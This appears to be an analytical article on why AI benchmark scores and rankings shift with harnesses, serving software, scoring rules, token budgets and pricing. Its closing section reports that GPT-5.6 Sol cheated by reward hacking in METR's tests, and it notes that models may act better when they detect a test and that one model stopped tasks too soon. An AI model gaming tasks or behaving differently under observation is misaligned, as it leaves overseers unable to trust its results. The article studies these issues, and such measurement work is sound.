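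There is better evidence that react is worse for every model, since all three scored lowest with it. When each model moved from its best harness to react, 15 results got worse and five got better. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time, but this overstates the evidence because the three models faced the same tasks and the comparison uses each model's highest and lowest scores. The test provides almost no evidence about the ranking. GPT-4o tied for second place under tool-calling and came last under react, but by only one task.

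#### A harness that hides the differences

Zhang and colleagues based their main experiment on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where a model has to download pages of trade records from an unreliable server, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean file. The original harness did all of this in ordinary code. With that harness, Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 out of 100 on the leaderboard, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

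The researchers then ran seven models on one of the tasks in two harnesses. In the original harness, all seven, from Claude Fable 5 to Llama 3.3 70B, submitted identical files. In a bare harness, where the model had to do the work itself, the files' accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

In the formula above, α was zero for the original harness. That harness didn't favour any model, but it removed the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. The bare harness is also flawed, because the model must write out every record in its final submission, and some of the zeros came from models that failed to do this.

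### Serving software and hardware

Programs that run open models on a server don't always give the same answers when they load the same model, because they round numbers differently. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the serving program changes benchmark scores, using five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran each model in five serving programs and a reference program on the same hardware, always taking the most probable token to avoid deliberate randomness. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 3.3 points.

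The largest gap between serving programs was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model on school mathematics. Most of the worst results came from one program, Ollama, rather than from serving software in general. Ollama had the lowest score in each of the three largest gaps, and without it the 16.6-point gap would have been 4.9 points.

In 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the five models kept the order they had in the reference program. In the one exception, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond by 2.5 points in the reference program but lost to it by one question in another program. Pape and colleagues point out that large gaps separated most of their models, which made the order hard to change.

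*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) used even smaller models but varied more of the settings. The study ran three models of about 1 billion parameters in five programs on six benchmarks. Again without deliberate randomness, switching from the reference program to Ollama changed Llama's results by 5.5 points on average and Gemma's by only 1.0. A comparison between those two models could easily depend on which program the tester used.

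The researchers also let each program use its own default settings, as a hurried tester would. About 39% of the variance came from the programs themselves, and the rest came from random sampling and the defaults. The defaults differ widely. For example, one program stops every answer after 16 tokens, while Ollama sets no limit. Testers can remove the variance due to defaults by using the same settings in every program. Both studies used small models and neither gave them long tasks with tools, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models.

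#### Errors by hosting companies

Most outsiders rent access to large open models from a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. When Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA Diamond, it retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the retries also failed. Several hosts rejected requests for GLM-4.6 because they were receiving too many, which lowered the model's score. Some hosts capped gpt-oss 120B's answers below the 32,000 tokens or more that the model needs on this test. Epoch AI resolves such errors before publishing scores in its regular results.

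The hosts did a noticeably worse job of serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the older Qwen3. Serving bugs usually disappear within weeks of a release, but evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is also when readers pay most attention to its scores. Nearly all these bugs lower scores, so they will tend to make new open models look worse than they are, particularly next to a closed model that its own developer serves.

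#### Memory limits on the test machine

Anthropic discovered the effect of computing resources on scores by accident, when its Terminal-Bench results didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the machine, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit.

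Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, so preventing the crashes hardly raised the score. Going from three times the recommended resources to no limit reduced crashes by only a further 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the model could then use methods that needed more resources.

A tight memory limit can favour some models over others. On one Terminal-Bench task that involves a statistical calculation, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others do the calculation with the standard library and finish well within the limit.

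When Anthropic repeated the test with its other models, the effect was in the same direction but differed in size. Anthropic didn't rigorously test other developers' models. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### Prompts and scoring rules

Small changes to the wording or layout of a prompt could greatly change older models' scores. Masoudian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which different spacing, capital letters and separators changed accuracy by up to 80 points on some tasks. Those results are a poor guide to current models.

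Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. One model on one benchmark is limited evidence, but the result fits Epoch AI's view that prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. Prompts matter more for agents, because an agent's prompt also describes the tools and the rules for using them, so a bad prompt amounts to a bad harness.

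How answers are marked can still change a score a great deal. The extra answer format that Artificial Analysis accepted for the Llama 4 models affected only two of the seven tests in its index, according to The Decoder. If all seven tests counted equally, Scout's 7-point rise on the index means it gained an average of about 25 points on those two.

Maverick stayed ahead of Scout, but its 13-point lead shrank by almost half. Even models from the same developer and release, like these two, can differ in how they phrase an answer. A reader who saw only the first version would have overestimated the gap in knowledge between them, because a good part of the difference came from wording.

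ComtradeBench's original scoring rule checked whether a submission was well formed and agreed with the model's own report, but it never compared the records with the correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues submitted a file of invented records and a file of correct ones, both scored 0.987.

In the bare harness, four models submitted perfect records, yet the original rule scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.948, Claude Fable 5 at 0.902, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.781 and GPT-5 at 0.768. The resulting ranking came from differences in paperwork. Many benchmarks do not have this fault. Tau-bench, for example, checks the final state of the customer database, and when the researchers corrupted one entry in a passing run, the run's score fell from 1 to 0.

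### How much error a gap contains

A model may owe its lead to luck in the choice of questions, as Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) warned, or to luck in the choice of harness. The standard error of the gap between two models can include both:

SE of gap = √(a/S + b/T + c/(S × T × R))

S is the number of harnesses, T the number of tasks and R the number of times each model runs every task in every harness. The letter a stands for the variance from harness to harness in the gap between the two models' scores, which arises because some harnesses suit one model better than the other. The letter b stands for the variance of the gap from task to task, and c for the remaining variance, which comes mainly from luck in single runs. A harness that helps both models equally adds nothing to a, b or c, because its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

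Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points for harnesses, 40 for tasks and 30 for single runs, so that a = 36, b = 1,600 and c = 900. An evaluator who uses one harness, 100 tasks and one run of each gets

√(36/1 + 1,600/100 + 900/100) = √(36 + 16 + 9) = √61 = 7.8 points

The evaluator could then spend extra money in several ways.

| Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per model | Standard error of the gap |
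|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 400 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 300 | 5.6 |

Using three harnesses reduces the error more than using four times as many tasks, and it takes fewer runs. With one harness, even a million tasks would leave an error of 6 points, because the term a/S doesn't shrink as tasks are added. A gap has to exceed 15 points in the first row and 11 in the last to be significant at the 5% level.

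The usual calculation leaves out the harness term. It would give √(16 + 9), or 5 points, for the first row, and the evaluator would call a gap of 10 points significant. The 5-point figure is right for a customer who will use the models only in the harness tested, but too small for a claim about the models in general.

The invented figure of 6 points for harnesses is realistic for some pairs of models. On Liu and Han's larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen3.8-27B by about 5 points in Claude Code, 2.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 13.5 in OpenCode, a standard deviation of 5.7. The gap between Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was about 10 to 12 points in all three harnesses, a standard deviation of about 1. The value of *a* therefore depends on which models are compared, even on one benchmark. An estimate of *a* from three harnesses is also very rough, and the formula assumes that the harnesses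 tested are a fair sample of those people use.

### When rankings survive a new harness

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these variances from real leaderboards. Their main data are 29,923 runs from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model), 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks in areas including web browsing, programming, science and customer service.

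Their statistical model treats the log-odds of solving a task as a sum. Each task has a difficulty, each model a skill and each harness a quality, and there are further terms for how well a particular model suits a task, a harness suits a task and a model suits a harness. Harness quality lifts all models together and so can't affect their order. The fit between model and harness can. From the estimated variances they calculate a reliability between 0 and 1:

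reliability = V/(V + E)

V is the variance of the models' lasting skill, and E is the error variance in their measured skill. E has the same three parts as the formula for a gap, but it is on the log-odds scale and applies to one model instead of a pair. The correlation between measured and lasting skill is the square root of the reliability.

Reliability on the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models in general (correlations of about 0.38 to 0.92) and from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, each a model in a given harness. A buyer can therefore use the same leaderboard to tell reliably which product did best, but learn little from it about which model is best, because a good fit between model and harness is part of what the buyer is paying for.

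Adding tasks would barely improve the reliability of model rankings. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites and already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well the rankings from two different harnesses would agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimate was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the agreement could be anywhere from almost none to moderate.

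The intervals are wide because the data are patchy. No benchmark has more than three harnesses. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has two harnesses and 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and harness, so only one model ran in both. Any estimate of how the harness affects the USACO ranking therefore depends mostly on the statistical model's assumptions. The high values for complete systems don't have this weakness, because estimating them doesn't require a second harness.

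These results are less reassuring than Liu and Han's, probably because the two studies compared different kinds of harness. Most of the nine leaderboards include both a general-purpose harness and one built for that benchmark. Liu and Han compared three well-developed coding products on bug fixing, the job they were made for. A ranking of coding models from one of those products will probably hold roughly in another, but that assumption is much less safe for web browsing or for a home-made harness.

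Outside coding, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. Averaged over the models, scores in the five harnesses were within 4.8 points of each other. But one Qwen model ranked first, at 93.6%, when a reviewer checked the work, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules. An overall test of whether the harness affected the models differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and the paper treats the changes in rank as a warning against relying on a single harness rather than as a precise ranking.

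A ranking becomes more reliable when it draws on several benchmarks, because a model's lucky fit with one of them counts for less. Hardy and colleagues project that, for the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Their combined estimates also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than a simple average of the scores did, though three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models. Even in the combined ranking, many neighbouring models are so close that the higher one has only about an even chance of really being better.

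## Token budgets and comparisons of token efficiency

Model rankings can also change with the token budget. A bigger budget gives a model more room to search, check its work and start again. A score under a fixed budget therefore depends on what the model can work out and on its token efficiency (how few tokens it needs to reach a given score).

Whether efficiency counts as part of capability depends on who is assessing the model. An official assessing whether a model can break into a company's network cares little about tokens, because an attacker can buy more of them. A company with a fixed monthly budget gets half as much work from a model that needs twice as many tokens at the same price per token. Developers now advertise efficiency alongside scores, so outsiders need to know how a token budget affects a score and what an efficiency claim leaves out.

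### What larger budgets add

The most useful evidence comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. They ran these models on five benchmarks and added AISI's existing results on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

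In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple harness, with compaction. In five runs per task, the model got no feedback on its answers, and in another five, the software reported whether each answer was right. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. If the model kept submitting the same answer, the software ended the run.

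| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
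| Cyber CTFs (71 hacking puzzles) | – | 50 million | all ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | three of five models still improving |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a much larger gain for software than the table does. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. The figures are compatible because the table measures gains from the top of the usual range, where most of the improvement has already happened. But AISI doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. From a score of 50%, the first would give 75% and the second 62.5%. Either way, testing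 with a limit of 1 million tokens considerably underestimates software ability.

On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a medical conversation offers no such check. But the plateau applies only to single long runs. When the researchers divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted only the best one, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would still need some way of knowing which of the ten answers was best. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Two evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same token budget if they divide it differently.

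Performance on cyber tasks kept improving over the widest range of token budgets. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a network attack scenario that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this scenario and on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose steadily with each tenfold increase in tokens, and the 59% gain in OpenAI's playbook comes from this study.

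Long tasks need more tokens in general. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the cheapest successful run by any model on each, and fitted a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^k

The exponent k was about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The data points scatter widely around the line, and AISI says the full analysis is forthcoming. Its rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) also climb faster than this formula allows. If a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens and k were 1, a task lasting a 40-hour week would take only 12 million tokens, not billions. AISI has good evidence that longer tasks need more tokens, but how many more is still uncertain.

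Newer models gained more from large token budgets. In the main study, they solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that allowed the comparison, and solved them more consistently on five. Their token efficiency improved less evenly. In the study's regression, the number of tokens written per solved task fell from the oldest model to the newest by about 75% on the cyber puzzles, 49% on HealthBench, 33% on Terminal-Bench and 19% on SWE-bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

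Because the study used a single harness, a small gain may reflect the harness as much as the task. A harness that organised long sessions better might have produced a larger gain from the extra tokens on SWE-bench Pro. The differences between benchmarks are therefore less certain than the general finding that tight budgets lower many scores. Readers also often can't tell how tight a budget was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published descriptions of tests on these benchmarks and found no token budget in 42 of them.

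### What a failure at the limit means

Let T be the number of tokens a model would need to solve a task in a given harness. If the tester stops the run at a budget of B, a failure at the limit means only that T is larger than B. The model might have finished 1,000 tokens later, or never. The measured score is

score(B) = share of runs with T ≤ B

and it can only stay the same or rise as B increases. It is therefore a lower bound on what the model would score with more tokens.

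A failed run is stronger evidence that a model can't solve a task if it ended for some reason other than running out of tokens. In AISI's runs with feedback on Terminal-Bench, models solved 65.8% of the tasks, ran out of tokens on 13.2%, and kept repeating the same answer on the remaining 21.0%. If the repeating runs were stuck, a larger budget would have given a score between 65.8% and 79.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, models solved 68.7% and ran out of tokens on only 0.3%, so a larger budget could hardly have raised the score above 69.0%. Readers who don't know how the failed runs ended can't tell that the Terminal-Bench score may depend much more on the token budget.

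Guessing when a model's scores will level off is risky. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls METR's early results on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The testers thought the models were so far below the required level that their scores would soon level off, but the scores kept rising as the models made more attempts.

The formula counts a run as successful if it contains a correct answer anywhere. In real use, people usually get the model's last answer, and a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and most sharply on HealthBench. Under that rule, a larger budget can lower the score. The low-budget result is then still a lower bound on the model's best performance, but not on its performance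 at every larger budget.

Token limits also distort trends, because they cut off the longest tasks first. At the current frontier, AISI's 80% time horizon for cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that seemed to double every 4 months would be doubling every 2.5 months. AISI takes this into account when wording its low-budget results. When it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, it gives the limit of 2.5 million tokens in the same sentence.

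### Models whose score curves cross

A tight budget does more harm to a comparison if it holds one model back more than the other. Imagine that model A finds the easy solutions quickly, while model B surveys each problem at length before starting work. With x as the number of tenfold increases in the budget above 100,000 tokens, their scores are

score of A = 40 + 10x

score of B = 20 + 20x

| Token budget | Model A | Model B | Leader |
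|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 20% | A by 20 points |
| 1 million | 50% | 40% | A by 10 points |
| 10 million | 60% | 60% | tie |
| 100 million | 70% | 80% | B by 10 points |

An evaluator with a limit of 1 million tokens will report that A is clearly better, and one with a limit of 100 million will report the opposite. Neither has made a mistake, and rerunning either test would give the same result.

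The crossing point moves if we compare the models at equal cost. If A's tokens cost $30 per million and B's cost $10, B can use three times as many for the same money. The curves then cross at about $33 per task, when A has used 1.1 million tokens. A customer who spends $50 per task would get better results from B, even though A leads at every token budget below 10 million.

Real curves probably cross less often than this example suggests. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), models trained with more computing power score higher at any budget. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would need about 25 times as much computing power during use to catch up. In AISI's study, newer models usually reached higher scores and began to succeed with fewer tokens, so the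 gap between generations widened without a crossing. Crossings are more likely between rivals of similar strength, which customers have the most trouble choosing between.

MIRI also found that scores levelled off in every release period it examined, which seems to conflict with AISI's cyber results. The tasks may explain the difference, because large budgets help most on long tasks with a clear sign of progress, such as gaining access to another machine on the network.

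### What token counts and prices leave out

Efficiency claims often count only output tokens, the ones a model writes. AISI's budgets also count input tokens, which make up nearly all the tokens in a long session because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose a session has 100 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens from the model and 1,500 from its tools. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total. Its input grows from 2,000 tokens at the second step to 198,000 at the last, for a total of 9.9 million. If another model writes only 400 tokens per step but needs 120 steps, with the same amount of tool output per step, its total output is 4% lower and its total input is 37% higher. A chart of output tokens would show the second model as more efficient.

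Most of that input is text the model has already processed. Developers can store the results of that processing in a cache and charge less for reusing them. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with 90% off for reading from the cache and 25% extra for writing to it. At these prices, the 100-step session costs $101.50 without a cache and about $14.70 with one. A cache usually works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same, so a harness that rewrites its opening instructions at every step loses most of the discount.

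Token counts from different models aren't in the same unit, because each model's tokeniser splits text differently. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that the tokeniser introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than before. The price per token stayed the same, so a page of text cost more. If a test gives the older and newer models the same budget of 1 million tokens, the newer model can fit about 23% less text into it.

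Token counts are harder to check when a model's reasoning is private. Developers charge for reasoning tokens as output, and AISI includes them in its budgets, but customers usually can't read them. If a chart counts only the answer, a model that uses 20,000 tokens to reason and 500 to answer appears to have used only 500. Outsiders who want to include the reasoning have to trust the developer's own count.

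A model with a lower list price per token can still cost more per task. Sonnet 5 had a list price per token 40% below that of Opus 4.8, but it used so many more tokens that an average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $2.29, against $1.97 for Opus 4.8. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave the costs as $1.53 for Sonnet 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic was temporarily selling Sonnet 5 at a third below its list price, which would reduce $2.29 to $1.53, so the discount probably explains the reversal.

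A model can generate fewer tokens than another and still cost more. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates the cost of output alone for tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. The token counts are rough, because most are published totals divided by an estimated number of tasks.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Price per million | Output cost per task |
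|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | 78,000 | $0.28 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 48,000 | $15 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 26,000 | $30 | $0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 37,000 | $25 | $0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 32,000 | $50 | $1.61 |

Fable 5 generated fewer output tokens than Opus 5 for nearly the same score, but its output cost 74% more. Kimi K3 generated almost twice as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its output cost slightly less. Leaving out input costs exaggerates some of these price gaps. Opus 5 is 42% cheaper than Fable 5 on output alone, but 26% cheaper on Artificial Analysis's full cost per task.

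A model's bill may include requests handled by a different model. Anthropic's safety filters pass certain requests from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* notes that customers still pay for these requests, so the filters raise Fable's cost per task for reasons unrelated to its efficiency.

### OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and emphasized their low cost in the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost.

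The settings behind this claim favour Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI compared Astra at xhigh reasoning effort with Fable 5.2 at max, Fable's most expensive setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine where a fallback model took over. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 46% to 54%, depending on its results on the other nine. Scoring Astra on the same 113 tasks would have removed this uncertainty.

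Max effort is a reasonable setting for showing a rival's highest score but a poor one for showing its cost, because the last few points are usually the most expensive. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, each at its highest setting. As thezvi points out, Fable drops to 62 at xhigh and ties with Astra. A developer could truthfully say that Fable leads by 3 points or that the two models are equal. If it combined Fable's cost at max with the claim that the models are about equally good, Fable would look worse than in either comparison alone.

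More effort doesn't always raise a model's score. The company Vals.ai ran Opus 5 at all five of its effort levels on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. The Decoder reports scores of 76.7% at low, 82% at medium, 89.8% at high, 88.3% at xhigh and 88.4% at max. The differences among the top three may be due to chance, but max cost much more than high without scoring higher. A rival that compared its own model with Opus 5 at max on this test would make Opus 5 look less efficient by counting extra tokens that customers would have no good reason to pay for.

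OpenAI had compared models at different effort levels before. Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* describes two comparisons with Opus 5 from an earlier launch. On AutomationBench, GPT-6 Sol at high effort beat Opus 5 at max for 9% of the cost. On a computer-use test, Sol at xhigh scored 60.5% and Opus 5 at medium scored 60.3%, with Sol about 80% cheaper. The second comparison is more informative because it shows the difference in cost for nearly the same score. Effort labels also don't match across developers. When AISI wanted strong settings for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, it chose xhigh for Anthropic's and high for OpenAI's.

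#### Lower prices or fewer tokens

OpenAI also presents GPT-6.2 as more token-efficient, but part of the cost saving comes from lower prices. Between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, Astra's input and output prices fell by 20%, to $8 and $40 per million tokens, and its price for cached input fell by 60%, to $0.40. If the 100-step session above used the same number of tokens and writing to the cache still cost 25% extra, the new prices would cut the bill from about $14.70 to $7.90.

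Artificial Analysis measured a 36% drop in Astra's cost per task, from $6.24 to $4.00. The price cuts would account for the whole drop if cached input made up 40% of the old bill. On Agents' Last Exam, though, the new Astra cost less than a third as much as the old one. The price cuts could have lowered that cost by at most 60%, even if every token had come from the cache, so Astra must also have used at least a sixth fewer tokens there, weighted by price. OpenAI reports a more direct figure for its internal benchmark GDPval v2, on which Astra wrote 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor and scored 6.2 points higher.

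OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Sol its efficient model and says that on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, it came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, with both at max. Sol's prices for input, cached input and output are each exactly a quarter of Astra's, so a fifth of the cost implies about 20% fewer tokens. On the Artificial Analysis index, Sol cost $1.01 per task and Astra $4.00, which suggests almost identical token use. Sol also scored 5 points lower, so it wasn't more token-efficient than Astra on that index.

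These corrections reduce OpenAI's advantage without removing it. thezvi complains that OpenAI listed its most extreme chart first, but also finds that in most of the charts the top scores are similar and OpenAI's models reach any given score for far less money. Readers can check this on a chart that shows several effort levels for each model, but not from the "5% of the cost" headline.

### What the score in a cost comparison means

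A cost comparison also depends on what the score measures. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tests models on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. With 206 tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, so Astra's lead over Fable could be due to chance, but its lead over Carbon is unlikely to be.

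On the main GDPx leaderboard, models get either full credit or none for each legal or financial task, and a task blocked by a safety filter lowers the score. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that gives partial credit and leaves out the three fields where safety filters are sometimes triggered. They think readers could defend either ranking as the right measure.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the score, as OpenAI recommends, gives the cost of a success only if the score counts complete successes. Under partial credit, ten half-finished contracts can score the same as five finished ones, though they aren't worth as much. Agents' Last Exam, the test behind OpenAI's headline claim, gives partial credit. Refusals also distort the comparison, because a refused task usually ends after few tokens and so lowers both the average cost and the score. A model that refuses often therefore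 looks weaker and cheaper to run than it is.

Kan and colleagues found that every model on GDPx's cost-performance frontier (the models that no other model beats on both cost and score) was OpenAI's, except DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the cheapest end. This is better evidence for OpenAI's general claim than its own charts, because OpenAI chose neither the tasks nor the settings for rivals' models.

A new mix of tasks can also change a verdict on efficiency. In an early summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer tokens, but cost more because its prices were 2.5 times Sol's. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis placed Astra 6 points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of Fable's cost. Astra scored 53 in the later article, compared with 61.2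 on version 4.1.1 of the index. The most likely explanation is a revision of the index rather than a change in the model.

### The case for measuring efficiency

Customers pay for tokens, wait for them and run into limits on their plans, so they need efficiency figures, even imperfect ones. A model that solves 60% of a company's tasks for $1 each will often be more useful than one that solves 65% for $20. Efficiency also matters to researchers, because a model can succeed by persistence alone if it gets enough attempts and someone confirms when an answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to stop models from guessing the answers, but repeated attempts still raised the score by 25 points when the software marked each answer, and by only 9 when it didn't.

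A model that understands a problem may also need fewer tokens to solve it, as in the ARC-AGI-3 runs, where the higher score cost less. In such cases, low token use is a sign of ability that scores under an unlimited budget would not show.

A model can also save tokens by stopping before it finishes a task. Testers at Every, a company that tries new models on its own work, found that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped too soon when they asked it to build complete software, according to thezvi. Counting tokens only on solved tasks, as AISI does, avoids rewarding this if the success rate is reported beside the count.

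Token efficiency matters much less when the question is whether a model is dangerous. The large token budgets that AISI recommends for cyber tests don't cost much. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for tests on The Last Ones with 10 million to 100 million tokens.

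## How the same faults affect safety findings

Safety tests also need a harness, a token budget and a scoring rule, and a poor choice of any of these can distort the results. Some safety tests measure dangerous capability, meaning whether a model could do something harmful, such as attack a computer network, if someone wanted it to. Others measure conduct, meaning how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it heeds warnings or admits failure.

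Capability tests usually err by understating what a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating is able to do so, even if the harness was flawed, but a failure may be due to weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did not get the model to show the most it can do. A score obtained under a tight token budget is likewise a lower bound. An understated score may lead a company choosing a coding assistant to pass over a good product. When a developer or a government is deciding which safeguards a model needs, an understated score can lead to the release of a dangerous model with too few of them.

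Evaluators who test a model's conduct want to know how often it will misbehave in the situations it will actually meet, not the most it can do. An unrealistic test can make their estimate too low or too high, because the model may behave better when it detects the test or worse when it misunderstands a contrived situation. Giving the model more tokens and better tools won't show which has happened.

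### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. They differ only in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated by reward hacking, and two of them have wide confidence intervals.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
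| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the set-up may have contributed to Sol's rate.

All three rules depend on a guess about what Sol would have done without the shortcut. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the run assumes neither, but it biases the result if Sol cheated mostly on the tasks it found hardest. Sol's honest ability probably lies between the first and last rows of the table.

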